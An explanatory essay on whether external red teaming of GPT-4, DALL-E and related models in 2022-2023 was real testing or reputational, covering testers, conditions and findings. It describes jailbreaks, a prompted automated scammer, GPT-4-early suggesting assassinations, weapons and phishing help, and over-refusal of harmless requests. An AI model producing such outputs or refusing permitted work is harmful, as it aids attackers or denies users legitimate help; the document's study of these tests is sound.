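# Was the external red teaming of frontier AI models in 2022 and 2023 real testing or a reputational exercise?

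## What outside testers were asked to do in 2022 and 2023

Red teaming means probing a system as an adversary would, to find its flaws before others do. It is called external red teaming when a company brings in outsiders to do this, usually by invitation and with access that the company grants them. In 2022 and 2023, developers of the most capable AI systems, often called frontier models, began using it before release. The best-known exercises were OpenAI's, on the image generator DALL-E 2 and on GPT-4, a language model that the company built into its chatbot, ChatGPT. Critics and defenders have argued ever since about whether those exercises were real testing or a way to improve the companies' reputations.

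### Where the practice comes from

The term "red team" comes from American war games of the Cold War, in which a red team played the Soviet side and tried to beat the officers whose plans were being tested. Computer security specialists adopted the idea. A company hires people to break into its own network, by technical means or by talking an employee into revealing a password, and then fixes the weaknesses they used. AI developers borrowed the term from computer security and broadened it to include testers who mostly type requests to a chatbot, read the answers and judge whether they could do harm.

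OpenAI stretched the term "red teaming" to cover several kinds of testing. Its system card for GPT-4, the document describing the model's risks, tests and safeguards at release, defined red teaming as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". A footnote conceded that much of the work was stress testing and boundary testing, meaning a search for unusual inputs that make a system fail. OpenAI kept the familiar term for simplicity but promised clearer language, partly to avoid "false assurances". *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), OpenAI's later submission to the US standards agency, also included innocent requests that lead to harmful answers. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes the US government's own definition from the 2023 executive order on AI, which describes red teaming as a structured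 search for flaws, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer.

How a model behaves in testing depends on how far its training has progressed. The developer first trains a large language model to predict the next word in a huge body of internet text, adjusting its internal numbers until the predictions are good. The result, called a base model, will continue almost any text but follows instructions poorly. In the second stage, fine-tuning, people rate the model's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to give more of the kinds of answers they prefer. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

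If raters reward only helpfulness, the model will help with anything, including a request for ways to kill people. To get refusals, developers must train it further, scoring a refusal of a dangerous request higher than an answer. This training is one kind of mitigation, which is any change a developer makes to the model, the product or the rules to reduce a hazard.

OpenAI named two versions of GPT-4, one from before that further training and one from after. GPT-4-early followed instructions but had minimal safety mitigations. GPT-4-launch, released to the public in March 2023, had gone through more fine-tuning for helpfulness and harmlessness. The base model gets little attention because the outside experts found it difficult to use.

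### The main exercises

OpenAI says its external red teaming began with DALL-E 2, its text-to-image model. It had made only preliminary risk assessments of two earlier models, GPT-3 and the programming model Codex. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reports that the company invited 23 external researchers in February 2022 to find as many flaws in DALL-E 2 as they could. In April, OpenAI opened a preview to a limited number of trusted users, according to its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022).

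The red teaming of GPT-4 came next and was larger. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022, began recruiting outside experts the same month, and had engaged more than 50 by the time of release. The Alignment Research Center separately tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help.

Two more exercises followed in the autumn of 2023, both on systems that handle images. GPT-4V is GPT-4 with the ability to take pictures as input, and the outsiders' task was to find out what that ability added to the risks. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), dated 25 September, groups their most useful feedback under six headings:

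- scientific proficiency
- medical advice
- stereotyping and "ungrounded inferences", which are guesses about a person that the picture cannot support
- disinformation
- hateful content
- visual vulnerabilities

Testers with medical training used the model both as laypeople seeking advice and as professionals. The card also describes much larger groups of trial users, including nearly 200 blind and low-vision people who piloted a tool for describing photographs. These users were trying out a product, and OpenAI did not count them as red teamers.

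OpenAI employees and outsiders tested DALL-E 3, which the company documented a week later, at several points in its development. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists four areas that OpenAI considered when designing the tests: biological, chemical and weapons risks; false or misleading images; sexual images, including unrequested ones; and bias in how the system depicts people. Testers could use the system through ChatGPT or through the API, the interface for programmers. These sometimes had different safeguards, so the same request could give different results.

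OpenAI mostly approached testers itself until 2023, when it also put out an open call for a standing Red Teaming Network, with applications until 1 December. It told applicants that as little as five hours in a year would be valuable. The selection criteria included expertise in a relevant field, fluency in more than one language and no conflicts of interest.

In 2022 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a study in which 324 paid crowd workers, most of them without special expertise, made nearly 39,000 attempts to draw harmful output from its language models. In July 2023 the company reported a narrower project, in which it had spent more than 150 hours over six months working with biosecurity experts to test whether its models could supply dangerous biological information. The following month several developers let attendees of DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas,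 test their models.

### How the GPT-4 exercise worked

OpenAI first chose subjects based on risks already observed in language models and fields where users were becoming more interested in them. It then approached researchers and industry professionals because of their earlier research or experience, primarily in fairness, alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), trust and safety, disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and OpenAI acknowledged in the card that how it recruited them had probably influenced which risks they looked for.

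*OpenAI’s red team* (Murgia, 2023), published in the *Financial Times* a month after release, is the most detailed outside report on these testers and draws on conversations with more than a dozen of them. They included Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor at the University of Rochester; Lauren Kahn, who studied military uses of AI at the Council on Foreign Relations; Anna Mills, who taught English at a Californian community college and tested for effects on learning; and Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester.

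At least one tester joined by a different route. Nathan Labenz got a preview of the unnamed new model because Waymark, a small video company he had co-founded, was already an OpenAI customer. He has told the story several times, first on his podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, in *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, an episode from two weeks after the model's launch. Within days of getting access, he told OpenAI that the importance of what it had built could not be overstated. When he asked what it was doing about safety review, staff told him that there was a red team and that he could join its Slack channel.

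Labenz's account is one man's recollection, but it describes the working conditions in unusual detail. The model accepted only text. Testers typed into a plain text box on OpenAI's site for developers, because ChatGPT did not yet exist, and one session could hold about as much as a 45-minute conversation. OpenAI did not disclose its training methods and said little about its safety plans. In a later account, which the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours rebroadcast on its podcast, Labenz added that OpenAI staff had told testers not to run benchmarks, the standard sets of scored questions researchers use to compare models. He got round this by trying benchmark questions one at a time by hand.

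Labenz saw three or four versions of the model in about two months. He described the earliest, which OpenAI later called GPT-4-early, as trained only to be helpful. A later version was labeled "Safety" and came with a note that testers should expect it to refuse requests in all the unsafe categories. In its 2024 submission, OpenAI explained the reason for such a sequence. Early access lets a developer learn what a model can do before any safeguards are in place, and later rounds are for finding gaps in the safeguards.

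Instructions to testers seem to have been loose. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions when the aim is to discover new risks, and that more structured campaigns may fix the subjects in advance. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Labenz recalled "little direction, encouragement, coaching, best practices, or feedback". The GPT-4 testing, or at least the part he saw, was therefore open-ended.

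Each tester wrote prompts that drew on their own speciality. Paul Röttger, an Oxford doctoral student who worked on detecting online hate speech, told the technology news site Sifted that he had asked the model for things like a recruitment message for Al Qaeda, advice on self-harm and a Twitter biography for a white nationalist. When the model complied, he reported it, OpenAI worked on the problem, and he tried again. Roya Pakzad, who researches technology and human rights, wrote prompts in English and Farsi to look for gender, racial and religious bias, with particular attention to head coverings. Labenz re-enacted past consultations with doctors and lawyers to compare the model's advice with the advice he had paid for, and only then moved on to plainly harmful requests.

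OpenAI described a repeated process in which staff guessed which areas carried the highest risk, had the experts test those areas, revised the guess, added mitigations and then put the model through the same steps again. The last dated test in the card was an internal test of GPT-4-launch on 10 March 2023, four days before the public release.

Testers reported their findings through the Slack channel and in written reports. Labenz submitted examples in a prescribed format and also sent longer summaries to the programme's staff and some of the company's leaders. In the format that Ahmad and colleagues describe for OpenAI's campaigns in general, testers record the prompt, the model's output, the category of harm, a risk level, and how they arrived at that level. OpenAI's staff then check each example against company policy. If a policy covers it, they decide whether the output broke the policy.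 If none does, they consider writing one or changing how the model should behave.

The company also uses some examples as starting points for automated tests that it can repeat with little effort on every new version. For GPT-4, OpenAI built such tests for categories like hate speech, self-harm advice and advice on illegal acts. It gave the model prompts designed to draw out each kind of content, and both software and people judged the results. Ahmad and colleagues say the red team helped guide some of the quantitative testing.

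### Hours, pay and headcount

Each expert spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, according to Murgia. Most of those she interviewed received about $100 an hour. If fifty people worked within that range, they spent 500 to 2,000 hours in total, or between a quarter of a year and a full year of work for one full-time employee. This would have cost $50,000 to $200,000 if everyone had accepted payment at that rate.

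Labenz is on the newspaper's list of interviewees, but by his own account he worked far longer than the forty hours at the top of the range. He says he put his other projects aside for two months and worked on the model more or less full time. He took no pay. He had heard that others were getting $100 an hour, but nobody at OpenAI mentioned pay to him and he never asked.

Labenz also counted fewer participants than OpenAI did: about 30, of whom he thought only half were engaged. The two figures probably describe different moments. OpenAI's "more than 50" includes everyone it had brought in by March 2023. Labenz saw the channel for about two months in the autumn of 2022, until OpenAI ended his participation after learning that he had discussed the model with people outside the project. His count would omit anyone who joined later or dealt with OpenAI outside that channel, and he has since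 called what he saw "a slice in time". His complaint about engagement could still be right, though, because the number of people invited is weak evidence of how hard they worked.

The dispute is over whether exercises like these were real tests that could uncover serious dangers and change what the developers released, or whether they served mainly to reassure the public.

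## What would count as substantive testing, and what as a reputational exercise

People who disagree about these exercises often mean different things by a real test, so "substantive" and "reputational" need definitions specific enough that evidence could show either label to be wrong. A test is substantive if it could uncover serious hazards the developer does not already know about, and if finding one would probably change the model, the product or the decision to release it. An exercise is reputational if its main effect is on what the public, customers or regulators believe about the model, and if they would have believed much the same whatever the testers had found.

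Testing can be substantive or reputational to different degrees, and one exercise can be both. For example, testers might find ten dangerous behaviours, and the developer might fix eight and then tell legislators that experts have checked the model for safety. The fixes would be real, but the legislators would have more confidence in the model than the tests justify. "Security theater" is a harsher charge, because it means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. The eight fixes would be a fair defence against that charge.

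Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done if its testers had found something worse, so the evidence has to come from the testers' instructions, their time and access, any commitments the company made beforehand, and what it did with their findings.

### Motive and function

A company's reasons for inviting outsiders in don't settle whether the testing was substantive. Capable testers may find a great deal even if the company hired them mainly for good press, and a company with sincere staff may learn nothing because it picked the wrong experts or pointed them at the wrong problems. The motives are also hard to separate, because a company that fears a scandal after launch has a selfish reason to look hard for flaws beforehand.

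Motive helps predict which harms a company will test for. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), an account of a workshop run by a Georgetown University research centre, reports that developers of commercial products may care mostly about product safety, such as false answers and banned content, while national security organisations care more about harm to society as a whole. A company guarding its reputation has more reason to test whether its chatbot tells racist jokes, which would embarrass it within days, than whether the chatbot gives a poisoner slightly better advice, which the public may never find out about.

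The number of findings doesn't show whether the testing was substantive either. CSET points out that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none, so a report with no findings may mean that the model is safe or that the search was poor. People also tend to hear "we will red-team this AI model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe afterwards, and a company can benefit from that misunderstanding without saying anything false. Outsiders will struggle to correct it because they can't see enough of the testing. *AI Red-Teaming is a Sociotechnical System. Now What?* (2024) argues that AI companies champion red teaming as proof of their responsibility while the public knows very little about how they do it.

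### What a working exercise needs

Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a policy brief from the research institute Data & Society, list conditions under which red teaming works:

- The organisers define the flaws well enough that everyone can agree when a tester has found one.
- Outside groups have full access to the system, and the organisers disclose what the testers discover.
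- The exercise is one part of a broader assessment.
- The people in charge have already committed plans and resources to dealing with the results.

They expect it to fail when people dispute what counts as a bad outcome, when the process is closed to outsiders, when nobody has the means to act on the findings, or when the organisers want a "seal of approval".

The brief came out in October 2023, too late for the GPT-4 exercise, but computer security already had similar customs. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes how a security red team and its host organisation agree on "rules of engagement" before they start. Under these rules, the host sets the scope, the threats that matter most and the kind of report it wants. It gives good-faith testers legal protection and lets them publish weaknesses after a grace period. The testers stay within the agreed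 bounds and report what they find responsibly.

Defining the flaws in advance, though, can keep testers from finding unexpected ones. At the public event at DEF CON in August 2023, more than 2,200 people took 50-minute turns attacking eight language models. The organisers had set 21 fixed challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, and judges accepted about half of the submissions as successful. But Friedler and colleagues note that the fixed list ruled out discovering any harm the organisers had not already thought of, and some participants said that this was not red teaming at all. A loose brief can therefore be the right choice when the aim is to learn what a new model might do, provided that someone follows up on unexpected findings.

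### Benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

Some of the disagreement comes from expecting red teaming to do what a benchmark does. A company worried about scammers using its chatbot, for example, could write 500 requests for help with fraud, put them to every new version and count the refusals. A benchmark like this is simple to repeat and makes models easy to compare, but it measures only harms that somebody has already defined.

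Red teamers can look for hazards that existing benchmarks miss. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team built an automated scammer that could hold a natural conversation with its victim. The team wrote a prompt that assured a model no one would be harmed and gave it persuasion techniques, then connected the model to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. Counting refusals would not have revealed this danger. A hazard that red teamers discover can also become the subject of the next benchmark. OpenAI did something similar when it turned testers' examples into automated tests.

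In computer security, a penetration test is an attempt by skilled people to break into a particular system. The US security standard reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* allows for agreed limits on time, resources and skills. A red team exercise is larger. The glossary entry for *red team exercise* from NIST, the US standards agency, describes a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes, to assess the security of the organisation as well as its systems.

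Typing requests into a text box is a much narrower activity than security red teaming, although AI testers also look for harm to users who have no hostile intent. The planning also differs. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming, none of which reported the stage in which a security team sets its scope and threat model before an attack.

An audit is an examination against stated criteria by a party with enough access and independence to reach and report its own verdict. A red team usually gives others a list of problems and lets them decide what to do. At Microsoft, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for reducing them. It is therefore normal that red teamers cannot stop a release, and criticism that their findings had no consequences should be directed at the developer or at the absence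 of an auditor.

Red teaming may work better when it is kept separate from auditing. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, cites a warning from the computer security literature of 2000 that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about their system's weaknesses. Invited testers on friendly terms with a developer may learn things that an inspector would not. But the developer cannot then fairly present their work as an inspector's approval of the model.

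### Two arguments

The critics' complaints about the exercises of 2022 and 2023 fit together like this:

1. The testers worked without a defined threat model, meaning a statement of who might cause which harm, by what means and with what resources.
2. The tests examined only a small share of the relevant risks, users, languages and uses.
3. The developer had not committed itself in advance to any consequence of a bad result, such as a delayed release.
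4. The developer used the exercises to reassure the public and regulators.
5. Therefore the exercises did more to make people feel safe than to make them safer.

Defenders start from the results:

1. Outside testers found real hazards.
2. Without them, the developer would have missed those hazards or found them later.
3. The findings led to mitigations that reduced the hazards in the released product.
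4. Therefore the exercises were real tests, and people were safer because of them.

Neither argument fully supports its conclusion. The critics' first three premises concern the design of the tests, but a badly designed test can still find many problems. To show that the testing was theater, critics must also show that it achieved little. Defenders must show more than that hazards were found and fixed, because testers who find ten may have missed a hundred, and fixing the ten would not show how dangerous the rest were.

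All seven premises could be true together. Experts with no threat model can still happen to find something alarming, a test that covers a tenth of the risks can be excellent on that tenth, and a developer can fix a problem that it never promised to fix. Only the conclusions conflict, over how much safety the exercises produced compared with how much confidence. Someone who worries mainly about hate speech and bad medical advice may be content with voluntary fixes. The lack of a commitment to delay or stop a release matters far more to someone who worries about a model helping to kill thousands of people, because some hazards may have no adequate fix.

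The two accounts do lead to different expectations about the record.

| Evidence | If the exercise was mainly theater | If it was mainly substantive |
|---|---|---|
| Working conditions | Little time or access, and little interest in what a real attacker could do | Enough time, access and freedom for experts to go beyond what staff had tried |
| Findings | General statements that experts took part | Specific hazards that lead back to particular testers, including some that internal tests had missed |
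| Changes | Only changes that the developer had already planned | Changes that follow a tester's report and survive retesting by others |
| Release | A date that holds whatever the testers report | A date or a set of features that moves when results are bad |
| Public statements | Broad assurances that leave out the gaps | Claims that stay within what the testers examined, with the known gaps listed |

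Some of the most cited evidence is consistent with both substantive testing and a reputational exercise. A conscientious developer might publish a system card that shows a dangerous answer from an early model beside a polite refusal from the final one, but so would a developer seeking good publicity, who would choose the pairs with care. A release on schedule is also ambiguous if the testers found nothing bad enough to delay it. The defenders' second premise is the hardest to check, because it depends on what the developer's own staff would have found, and when. Outsiders rarely see internal test results, so the best substitute is a case where an outsider caught a hazard that internal tests had missed.

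### Six exercises compared

Feffer and colleagues searched reports and news stories for recent exercises, selected six to look for patterns across developers, and found support for both arguments. The six were Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on its language model Gopher, Anthropic's two on the first Claude and Claude 2, and the DEF CON event. For each exercise, they asked how the organisers defined red teaming, which model was tested, what threat model the testers used, who the testers were, what resources they had, and what the exercise led to.

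The exercises had little in common beyond the name. Some organisers ran a single round, while OpenAI and Microsoft ran several and used early results to choose what to examine next. A few exercises had specific goals, such as finding risks to national security, but broad goals, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, were more common. Developers hoped that a broad goal would lead testers to try many kinds of risk, but it did not always do so. In Anthropic's study with crowd workers, some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of risk because harmful answers of that kind were easy to get.

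That result supports the critics, because it shows that a search meant to be wide can narrow without a threat model. Feffer and colleagues do not conclude that tight instructions are always better, since they can bias testers towards what the organisers already had in mind. Handpicked experts, who usually had more time and looser limits than crowds, explored different risks and in more depth. Testing in two of the cases, including GPT-4, lasted six or seven months before release, while the crowds had roughly 30 to 50 minutes for each task.

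All six exercises exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. This is the study's most useful finding for defenders of red teaming, because it bears on what developers would have known without it. However, the study compared published accounts, and the other methods might have caught the same problems if someone had run them for longer. Some of the red teamers were employees or crowd workers, so the finding is about red teaming in general and only partly about invited experts.

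None of the six exercises led the developer to withhold the model. Critics can fairly point to this, but the sample is biased in their favor. A company that drops a model after bad results has little reason to publish a report about it, and a search for reports and news stories would then miss the case. The developers may also have reduced the hazards to a tolerable level, but readers cannot tell whether they did. Feffer and colleagues found that developers often gave no specifics about their mitigations, and that no standard existed for reporting whether a mitigation had worked.

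Organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases. Anthropic released every attack from its crowd-worker study. For GPT-4 and Gopher, the developers published a selection. The others withheld their examples, partly because the models were already public or the subject was national security, and details could have helped an attacker. That is a reasonable ground for withholding examples, but it does not explain why none of the six disclosed the full cost of the exercise, which would help outsiders judge how serious the effort was and would be of little use to an attacker.

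The study also warns that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release, because its members work for the company that wants to release the model. Outsiders may be more willing to do so, but they usually lack the power to block it. Feffer and colleagues suggest mixed teams and some mechanism for disclosing what the team recommended and what the developer did about it.

### Harms that people agree on and harms that they dispute

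The second half of the study surveys 104 research papers on red teaming and on jailbreaking, which means getting round a model's refusals. Feffer and colleagues sorted the papers by the kind of risk. A risk is "dissentive" if people may disagree about what it is or how dangerous it is. Their main example is hate speech, which has many definitions. They also class as dissentive the question of how to build a bomb, which researchers use as a standard test even though related information is on Wikipedia. A risk is "consentive" if people agree on its definition and danger whatever the context, as with leaks of private information or the writing of phishing messages. They acknowledge that real risks lie on a spectrum between the two.

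Of the 104 papers, 69 covered only dissentive risks, 19 covered only consentive ones, 14 covered both, and two left harm to be defined from scratch. Methods also varied, with people attacking a model by hand in 20 papers and with help from AI in 42, for example to generate the prompts. Another 14 papers used a program that altered a prompt repeatedly until something went wrong, and 28 targeted a particular weakness, such as a model's poor grasp of less common languages.

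Feffer and colleagues think the balance is wrong, because effort spent on disputed harms takes attention away from harms that nobody would accept and can make models refuse harmless requests. They cite work led by Paul Röttger, one of GPT-4's testers, in which models refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke. Their categories are open to challenge, since many people would want a chatbot to refuse a request for bomb-making instructions even if they disagreed about how much the instructions would help a bomber. The survey covers published research, so its proportions may not match what OpenAI's testers did.

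The distinction is still useful for judging the defenders' first premise. Both sides can agree that a tester who gets a model to print a stranger's home address has found a real hazard, but they may disagree about one who gets it to write an offensive joke. A long list of such jokes will persuade only people who already thought them dangerous.

Several researchers told OpenAI and Anthropic how to defeat their models' safeguards, but the weaknesses mostly persisted. Feffer and colleagues describe one exception, in which OpenAI responded to an attack that made ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data. The company changed the product and its terms of use, but only after the researchers published their paper, 90 days after notifying it. These researchers were uninvited and worked on products already in use, so their experience is only indirect evidence about testing before release.

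### What the charge of "security theater" was aimed at

Feffer and colleagues, whose study is subtitled "silver bullet or security theater", write that "gestures towards red-teaming" as a cure for every possible risk "verge on security theater". This claim is narrower than the verdict on the companies that the subtitle might suggest. They repeatedly note that they worked from public disclosures, and they allow that companies may be using red teaming and other methods effectively in private. They also call the existing tests necessary, though perhaps insufficient. Public comments to NIST, which they analysed as a check, were generally consistent with their conclusions.

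So the charge rests mainly on the critics' fourth premise, that the exercises were used to reassure. Feffer and colleagues warn that vague reporting and unclear follow-up could reduce red teaming to "an approval-stamping process", in which a company can say that it has tested a model without saying what it found or fixed. This warning is general, and judging whether the DALL-E 2 and GPT-4 exercises went that way requires looking at their own records.

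To make such records easier to judge, the study ends with a bank of questions for organisers to answer at each stage.

- **Before the test:** Which version of the model will people examine, and with which safeguards in place? What is the threat model, and why does this weakness have priority over others? How much risk is acceptable? What would count as success, and could someone else reproduce the exercise? Who is on the team, what are its likely blind spots, and what incentives do its members have?
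- **During the test:** How much time and computing power do the testers have, and does this match what a real adversary would have? What are their instructions? What access, methods and automated tools can they use?
- **After the test:** Who will see the reports, and when? What is the justification for withholding any details? What did the exercise cost in time, money and expertise? Did it succeed by the standard set at the start? Who is in charge of the mitigations, how will anyone know whether they work, and what holds that person to account?

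Feffer and colleagues offer the list as a starting point, and a company could answer every question on it and still run a poor test. The question about acceptable risk is the most demanding because it has to be answered before testing begins. A developer that has already written down its limit cannot easily decide afterwards that whatever the testers found was tolerable.

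## Hazards that outside testers found

Defenders of the exercises start from the claim that outside testers found real hazards. This is true of GPT-4, but the evidence is much better for some subjects than for others. Most of it comes from the system card, reprinted in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI rarely named testers beside their findings in the card, so the testers' later interviews help to show who found what.

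### Chemistry

Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, produced the most striking result. He had used early versions of GPT-4 since September 2022, according to the university's *Large language models could be the catalyst for a new era of chemistry* (2023), about six months before the model's release.

A language model working from memory is unreliable on chemistry, because it can make up a compound's properties as fluently as it recalls them. So that GPT-4 could look things up, White connected it to a search of scientific papers, a public database of molecules and the web. He also gave it one program that checked whether a supplier sold a compound, and another that proposed changes that a laboratory could realistically make to a molecule. OpenAI refers only to "the red teamer", but its description matches what White told Murgia.

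The model worked in a loop. It wrote down what it needed to know and named a tool, a program ran the tool and added the result to the text, and the model chose its next step. The published example started with a harmless leukemia drug, dasatinib. GPT-4-early had to find compounds that act on the body the same way, modify one so that no patent covered it, and buy the result or draft an email to a company that makes molecules to order. At one point it got an error because it had entered a compound's name into a tool that accepted only structural formulas, so it tried to look up the formula. White used this method to find alternative chemicals that he could buy, and OpenAI noted that the same method could find substitutes for dangerous ones.

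White told Murgia that he had also used GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent, and that the model, with the added tools, had found somewhere to make it. This is hard to reconcile with the system card, where OpenAI wrote that testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. OpenAI may have been referring to GPT-4 without tools, or may have used "engineer" to mean designing a molecule that works, which is far harder than proposing one. Neither account mentions anyone making the compound or checking its toxicity, so the evidence shows only that GPT-4 could propose a candidate.

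The tester also tried the last step himself by ordering one of the harmless compounds. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the parcel arrived at his home anyway. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier had recognised him as an academic or made a mistake. Few people testing a chatbot would have thought to place such an order, though one order proves little about suppliers in general.

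The chemistry finding has the best published follow-up of any from the exercise. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024), which White co-wrote, describes ChemCrow, which connects GPT-4 to 18 tools. ChemCrow planned how to make an insect repellent and three catalysts and ran the work on a robotic laboratory platform at IBM, and all four attempts produced the intended compound. Four expert chemists also compared answers from ChemCrow and from GPT-4 without tools on 14 tasks, and strongly preferred ChemCrow's. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* gives the accuracy scores as 9.24 out of 10 for ChemCrow and 4.79 for GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 alone did better only on easy tasks that it could answer from memory, such as how to make paracetamol.

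These results support White's central claim that tools make a model that is poor at chemistry useful for it. They don't cover the dangerous use, because ChemCrow stops work when it recognises a controlled chemical. Bran and colleagues also play down the added risk, writing that someone with access to the same tools could use them one at a time and would probably get the same result.

White helped write the paper, so it is not independent confirmation. *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (2023), by a separate group, is better independent evidence. It described a similar system about a month after GPT-4's release, and the group withheld its code, data and prompts because of safety concerns.

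### Weapons proliferation

Other testers examined whether GPT-4 could help someone develop, acquire or spread nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. They put the same questions to the model and to ordinary search engines. Research was faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, and the information was no less accurate. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was the model's ability to gather public but hard-to-find information and explain it to a non-expert.

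This was one of the few direct comparisons in the exercise, but OpenAI left out nearly everything a reader would need to judge it, including how many questions the testers asked, whether the same person researched each question twice, and who checked the answers. In *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Gaulkin (2023) wrote that no rigorous testing had compared GPT-4's speed with other methods. The remark may apply only to one tester's work. Even so, OpenAI published nothing that would persuade someone who doubted that GPT-4 saved several hours.

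The model gave testers general information about past weapons programmes, useful criticism of their plans for obtaining materials, and leads on equipment and facilities. But many answers were too vague to use, impractical or wrong, and the model repeated popular misconceptions about radioactivity. Longer answers contained more errors, and requests for multi-step instructions were especially likely to produce vague or inaccurate answers.

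The model's errors often sounded convincing, which complicates OpenAI's claim that it would also be most useful to people without formal scientific training. The testers were experts and could reject the bad answers, but a beginner might follow one and lose more time than the model had saved. OpenAI reported no trial with beginners.

Specialists who had not taken part also doubted that information was the main obstacle. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks told Gaulkin that the model didn't seem to supply the scientific steps between obtaining materials and having a working weapon. John Burden, a Cambridge researcher who studies how to evaluate AI systems, questioned whether research was the biggest barrier but worried about the time a model could save.

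Outsiders can't check much of this because OpenAI published few examples from the weapons tests. Sarah Shoker, the OpenAI researcher credited with this part of the work, said the aim was to inform well-meaning readers without informing bad actors.

### Cybersecurity

The findings on computer security mostly concerned GPT-4's limits. OpenAI hired outside specialists to test whether the model could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It could explain some weaknesses if the program was short enough to read in one go, but it was poor at writing exploits, the code an attacker uses to take advantage of a weakness. In one published example, GPT-4-launch identified five problems in a sample program, including such textbook mistakes as an outdated way of protecting passwords and a secret key written into the code. OpenAI judged the model less effective than existing tools at finding new and complex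 weaknesses.

GPT-4 did better at phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get people to hand over passwords or open harmful files. One tester followed a typical phishing routine and had the model draft emails aimed at a company's employees. The drafts were realistic when testers supplied background on the target. The model struggled to identify targets or use recent information, so OpenAI did not consider it a ready-made upgrade for attackers. OpenAI gave no figures on how often people would fall for the messages.

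Lauren Kahn, of the Council on Foreign Relations, looked at how the model might help in a cyberattack on military systems. She told Murgia that she had not expected "quite such a detailed how-to", though she also told Gaulkin, "I didn't think it was that scary."

Her account of the work explains how an answer can be alarming to read and still add little to what an attacker could find elsewhere. She spent about ten hours testing the model, mostly the version without safety training, and asked whether anything about it made it much more dangerous than Google. The detailed procedures struck her as slightly new, but she thought most of the risk came from existing malicious people having one more tool.

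### Propaganda and bias

OpenAI's boldest claim about its testers' results was that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many domains, especially when a human edited its work. When asked how to turn two factions of a group against each other, the model offered plausible suggestions. Given personal details about a target, it wrote realistic messages for that person. It could also produce text favourable to autocratic governments in several languages, and it responded to slight hints about what the user wanted to hear. OpenAI called the work on languages preliminary.

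The testers' evidence that GPT-4 could persuade people is thin. OpenAI described testers judging the model's output, but reported no experiment that measured whether anyone's opinions changed. Researchers had already run such experiments with GPT-3, an earlier and weaker model, and found its political appeals nearly as persuasive as those written by people. OpenAI cited that work and expected GPT-4 to be more persuasive. So the hazard was probably real, but the testers mostly confirmed something the company already believed.

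Bias in language models was also well known by then. OpenAI reported that both GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch reinforced stereotypes, and that some versions hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. Boru Gollo, the Nairobi lawyer, told Murgia that at one point the model "acted like a white person talking to me", and that it could give a prejudiced answer when asked about a particular group. Maarten Sap, who studies toxic language at Carnegie Mellon University, found that the model's portrayals of men and women reflected social disparities. He also tried hard to get it to recommend conversion therapy to him as a queer person, but it pushed back, even when he posed as someone religious or from the American South.

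Roya Pakzad's comparison of English and Farsi was more original. She found overt stereotypes about marginalised communities, even in later versions of the model. She also found that its Farsi answers contained a higher proportion of made-up names, numbers and events than its English ones. Farsi speakers would therefore get less accurate answers, which a tester who spoke only English could not detect.

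OpenAI's published test of other languages could not have caught this, because the model only had to pick one of four answers and could not make up a name. The company used software to translate a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and reported that GPT-4 beat the best earlier English scores in 24 of 26 languages. OpenAI also acknowledged designing and testing its safety measurements mostly in English. It may have had unpublished results on Farsi, but this is the clearest case on the public record of an outsider finding something that the developer's tests would have missed.

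### Which findings needed outsiders

OpenAI could have found some of the most shocking results without outside help. Nathan Labenz, for example, said in Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models* that he once posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, and GPT-4-early suggested assassinating leaders in the field, with names and reasons for each. The prompt required no special knowledge, and that version had few safeguards. The same is largely true of the hate speech and self-harm advice that Paul Röttger elicited. He said in *'The risk surface is massive'* (Smith, 2023) that developers were getting better at reducing known risks and that unknown ones would emerge as more people used the models.

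The case for outside testers is stronger when it takes expertise to tell a good answer from a bad one. In the ChemCrow paper, Bran and colleagues had both the four chemists and a language model grade the answers. The language model rated plain GPT-4 higher because its answers were fluent and looked complete, while the chemists found the factual errors and preferred ChemCrow. An OpenAI employee with no training in chemistry could easily have made the same mistake as the language model and missed how much the tools improved the answers.

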